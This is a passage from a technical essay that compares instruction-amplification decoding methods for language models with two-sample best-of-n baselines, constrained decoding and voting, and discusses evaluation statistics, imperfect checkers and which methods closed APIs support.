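In *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025) reran the comparison between min-p and other sampling methods on GSM8K, using the base and instruction-tuned versions of nine models. They tried 31 temperatures and, for methods with a second parameter, six values of that parameter. When they compared each method's best score over the same number of settings, min-p was largely indistinguishable from the others. In one of the original experiments, min-p's inventors had tried about twice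 as many settings for min-p as for nucleus sampling and about ten times as many as for plain sampling.

Schaeffer and colleagues also reanalyzed the original human ratings. Of twelve comparisons between min-p and another method, five favored min-p at the usual 5% significance level. But making more comparisons raises the probability that at least one will reach that level by chance. The Bonferroni correction allows for this by dividing the 5% by the number of comparisons, and only one result remained significant after it was applied.

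The same correction weakens *IntentCoding*'s results. Five of its twelve leads over greedy decoding passed the unpaired test and nine passed the estimated paired test, but after the correction only one passes the unpaired test and four pass the paired one. Those four are all three results on CodeConstraints and DeepSeek-Coder's result on HumanEval. The correction is strict, and leading in all twelve comparisons is still good evidence of some benefit, but the evidence for a benefit on any particular benchmark is weaker than it appears from the table of scores.

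Another warning sign is a comparison at a setting where the baseline performs poorly. Ji and colleagues developed Best-of-K, a sampling rule designed to cover good alternatives within a small number of samples. At a temperature of 0.9, it raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on a mathematics test from 53.0% to 71.6%. They also report a rise from 64.4% to 69.6%, apparently at a lower temperature. If so, lowering the temperature alone would have closed most of the first gap.

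In a test of amplification, the baselines should get as much tuning as α, and all tuning should use problems excluded from the final score. Suppose ten values of α are equally good, with a true success rate of 50%. On 100 problems, the best of the ten would score about 58% on average if their errors were independent. The real inflation is smaller because all ten are tested on the same problems, but it still favors the method with more settings.

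A paired test needs the result of each method on each problem. Suppose amplification solves 15 problems that the baseline fails, and the baseline solves 5 that amplification fails. If the methods were equally good, each of these 20 disagreements would be like a coin toss, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time. If the counts were 25 and 15, the gain would still be 10 problems, but a split at least that uneven would occur about 15% of the time. Published totals don't distinguish these cases. Weidmann and colleagues used a similar test for scores that aren't just right or wrong. They randomly swapped the two methods' results on each prompt thousands of times and counted how often the difference was at least as large as the real one.

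A fair comparison should also test all methods on the same prompts, in several wordings. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) gave models ten variants of each IFEval prompt and required success on all ten. The most reliable open model fell from 92.1% to 71.0%, and the least reliable from 58.0% to 22.2%. A gain on one wording may not carry over to another, as Dong and colleagues also found using five wordings of the same rules.

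Finally, the test needs a measure of quality that doesn't depend on compliance. For *XTC*, two judging models scored the text's overall quality, and 150 paid raters judged fluency and creativity separately.

### Two ordinary answers for the cost of one amplified answer

Classifier-free guidance and its relatives run the model twice per token. The same computation could produce two ordinary answers. On CodeConstraints, Qwen2.5-Coder complied 46% of the time with greedy decoding and 47% with nucleus sampling. If each of two samples complies with a probability of 0.46, independently of the other, and a perfect checker picks a compliant one whenever there is one, the success rate is

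$$1 - (1 - 0.46)^2 = 0.71$$

IntentCoding scored 63% when it kept one partial program and processed two texts per step. With four partial programs, it processed eight texts per step and scored 65%. So the simple baseline could do better, at least in theory.

The 71% is an upper limit because two answers to the same problem share its difficulty. If *p* is the model's chance of solving a particular problem, and μ is the average of *p* over all problems, then

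$$\text{pass@}2 = 1 - (1-\mu)^2 - \text{Var}(p)$$

The variance is zero only if every problem is equally hard. Suppose the model always solves 40 problems out of 100 and has a 10% chance of solving each of the other 60. The average is still 46%, but at least one of two samples is correct on only about 51% of the problems.

Real samples are far from independent. In Sanchez and colleagues' experiment, the smaller CodeGen model solved 11.0% of HumanEval with one sample and 17.0% with ten, while ten independent samples would have solved 69%. The samples were probably similar because the temperature was only 0.2. In Guo and colleagues' experiment, CodeLlama 7B rose from 32.1% with one sample to 67.2% with ten, while ten independent samples would have reached 98%.

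Guo and colleagues' two figures imply that pass@2, the chance that at least one of two samples is correct, is between 36% and 54%. The lower bound holds because each extra sample adds less than the one before, and the upper bound follows from independence between samples. If the problems' difficulty follows a beta distribution, a common assumption for probabilities, pass@2 is about 44%.

That is the score Tian and Zhang report for the same model in their main experiment, where Selective Prompt Anchoring raised it from 33.6% to 44.0%. Their experiment also used the benchmark's tests to decide when to try again, so a second ordinary sample might account for the whole gain. The estimate combines experiments with different setups, so it isn't conclusive, but it shows why the missing control is important. The always-on version scored 40.5% without using the tests, so retrying can't explain that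 result.

*On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (2025) found that accuracy levels off as the number of samples grows, with some questions never solved. It also found that models solved different hard questions at different temperatures. *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (2026) likewise argues for spreading a fixed number of samples over several temperatures, which takes no more compute than drawing them all at one. This is a natural alternative to an ensemble of strengths, and it needs no second prompt. An amplified answer could also be one of the samples.

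The two-sample baseline would have too much of an advantage over DIRECTER, which is only about 16% slower than ordinary decoding once the answer has started. For IntentCoding with four partial programs, a fair baseline could use eight samples or a beam of width 8.

### What happens without a perfect checker

If nothing can tell the two answers apart, the program has to pick one at random, and the success rate returns to 46%. An imperfect checker falls somewhere in between. Suppose it judges both good and bad answers correctly with probability *a*, and the program returns the second answer whenever the checker rejects the first. With independent samples, the success rate is *p*[*p* + 2*a*(1 − *p*)]. For *p* = 0.46:

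| Accuracy of the checker | Success rate with two samples |
|---|---|
| 100% | 71% |
| 90% | 66% |
| 70% | 56% |
| 50% (a coin toss) | 46% |

To match IntentCoding's 63%, the checker would have to be right about 84% of the time, or more often if the samples aren't independent.

The model's own probabilities are a poor substitute for a checker. Beam search, which relies on them, lowered Qwen2.5-Coder's score on CodeConstraints from 46% to 35%.

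Voting works better on tasks where answers can match exactly. On GSM8K, Shi and colleagues drew 20 solutions per problem from the small Llama 2 chat model and took the most common final answer. This scored 36.9%, compared with 28.8% for beam search. Voting doesn't help when there are only two samples, since neither can outvote the other, or when the outputs are essays, which almost never match.

When an instruction sets a tone or role, the checker would usually be another model. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) tested a judging model that scores answers against a list of criteria. Using the judge to choose the best of *N* finished answers helped more as *N* grew. Using it to guide a beam search by scoring unfinished answers was less reliable, and on one set of science questions Llama 3.1 8B did worse with this method than with no judge.

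*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) constructs problems where guided beam search does much worse than sampling, even though the scores contain no errors. In one of them, the search drops every partial text with a certain first token unless the beam is wider than 2^(*H*/2 − 1), where *H* is the length of the text in tokens. For 40 tokens, that is 524,288. These problems are designed to be worst cases, but they are a theoretical reason for caution about IntentCoding, which also ranks unfinished programs by a score, because a high score partway through doesn't guarantee that the finished program will be good.

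### Forbidding the wrong tokens

Constrained decoding enforces a rule by removing every token that would break it. In the example about the sea, the program would delete "The" and rescale the remaining probabilities, giving "Deep" 0.82 and "Salt" 0.18. Every answer then follows the rule, and the model runs only once per token.

For a format such as JSON, a grammar specifies which characters may come next, and the program removes the tokens that don't fit. Commercial services offer this. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* page describes a strict mode in which the output always follows a structure the developer defines. Developers can also write a grammar for the input to a tool. They can also add a number between −100 and 100 to a token's logit, and −100 practically bans the token.

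In *Token Constraint Decoding Improves Robustness on Question Answering for Large Language Models*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured how much it can help to restrict a model's output to the permitted answers. They added irregular spacing to multiple-choice prompts, such as an extra space after "Answer:". Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy on CommonsenseQA fell from 62.1% to 34.3%. Restricting the output and listing the permitted answers in the prompt together brought it back to 56.1%. Gemma 3 1B fell from 43.0% to 0% and recovered to just over 40%.

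Random guessing among the five options would score about 20%, so Gemma's 0% must mean it was answering in a form the grader didn't accept. The method corrected the form, so the grader could count Gemma's correct answers. It works only when someone can list the permitted answers in advance. Yao and colleagues tested it only on small models.

A grammar can't make the rest of the answer good. For example, a model that can't use commas may write "Paris France" instead of rephrasing the sentence.

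Best-of-*n* selection generates *n* complete answers and keeps one that passes a check. It can enforce rules that no grammar can express, but only if at least one answer already follows them:

| Constraint | Constrained decoding | Best-of-*n* |
|---|---|---|
| Valid JSON with certain fields | Guarantees it if the output finishes within the length limit | A short program can check it |
| No commas | Guarantees it | A short program can check it |
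| At most 50 words | Can stop the text, but not bring it to a proper end | A short program can check it |
| A function that returns a set of 99 integers | Can enforce valid code, but generally not what the code does | A program can run the function |
| A cheerful tone | Has no definite rule to apply | Needs a person or a judging model |

Pass@*k* equals the score of best-of-*k* with a perfect checker, so the rise from 32.1% to 67.2% on HumanEval shows how much drawing ten samples can help when good tests exist.

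Compliance is easy to check on CodeConstraints, where IntentCoding makes its largest gains. For example, a few lines of code can run a function and count the integers it returns. The case for amplification is stronger for tone, role and other instructions that a program can't check, because the two-sample baseline then depends on a fallible judge. Amplification can also help when the model almost never complies, since drawing more samples then rarely produces one that does.

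Training is another alternative for instructions that are hard to check. The small add-on network in *DIAL* raised Gemma 2 9B's score on IFEval from 72.8% with ordinary prompting to 76.9%. That gain is about the same as the average gain from guidance in the same paper, and the network doesn't require a second full run of the model. However, 376 of the 541 IFEval requests had appeared in the network's training data, without the text of their constraints. *DIAL* reports similar gains on the other 165.

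### Who can run each method

Guidance needs the logits of the whole vocabulary, or at least of every plausible token, under both prompts. Most commercial services don't provide them. OpenAI's API returns log-probabilities for at most 20 tokens at each position, and for some models it returns none. *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes an error message according to which log-probabilities aren't available for reasoning models.

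With 20 log-probabilities per position, a developer could imitate guidance by requesting one token at a time under each of the two prompts. A 500-token answer would take 1,000 requests, and the signal would be unknown for any token missing from either list. Each request would also have to continue an unfinished answer. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* says these models reject such requests.

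Best-of-*n* and constrained decoding are much easier to use with closed models. OpenAI lets developers request up to 128 answers at once and charges for the tokens in all of them. Anthropic supports structured outputs on Claude Fable 5.2, except for organizations that manage their own encryption keys.

Tests of amplification on the strongest systems would therefore have to come mainly from the companies that run them. IntentCoding, system prompt strength and DIRECTER were all published in 2026, but they were tested on open models with no more than 34 billion parameters. OpenAI and Anthropic both let developers raise the amount of reasoning, so a fair test on a reasoning model should compare amplification with two baselines that use the same computation: drawing two samples, and reasoning for longer without amplification.
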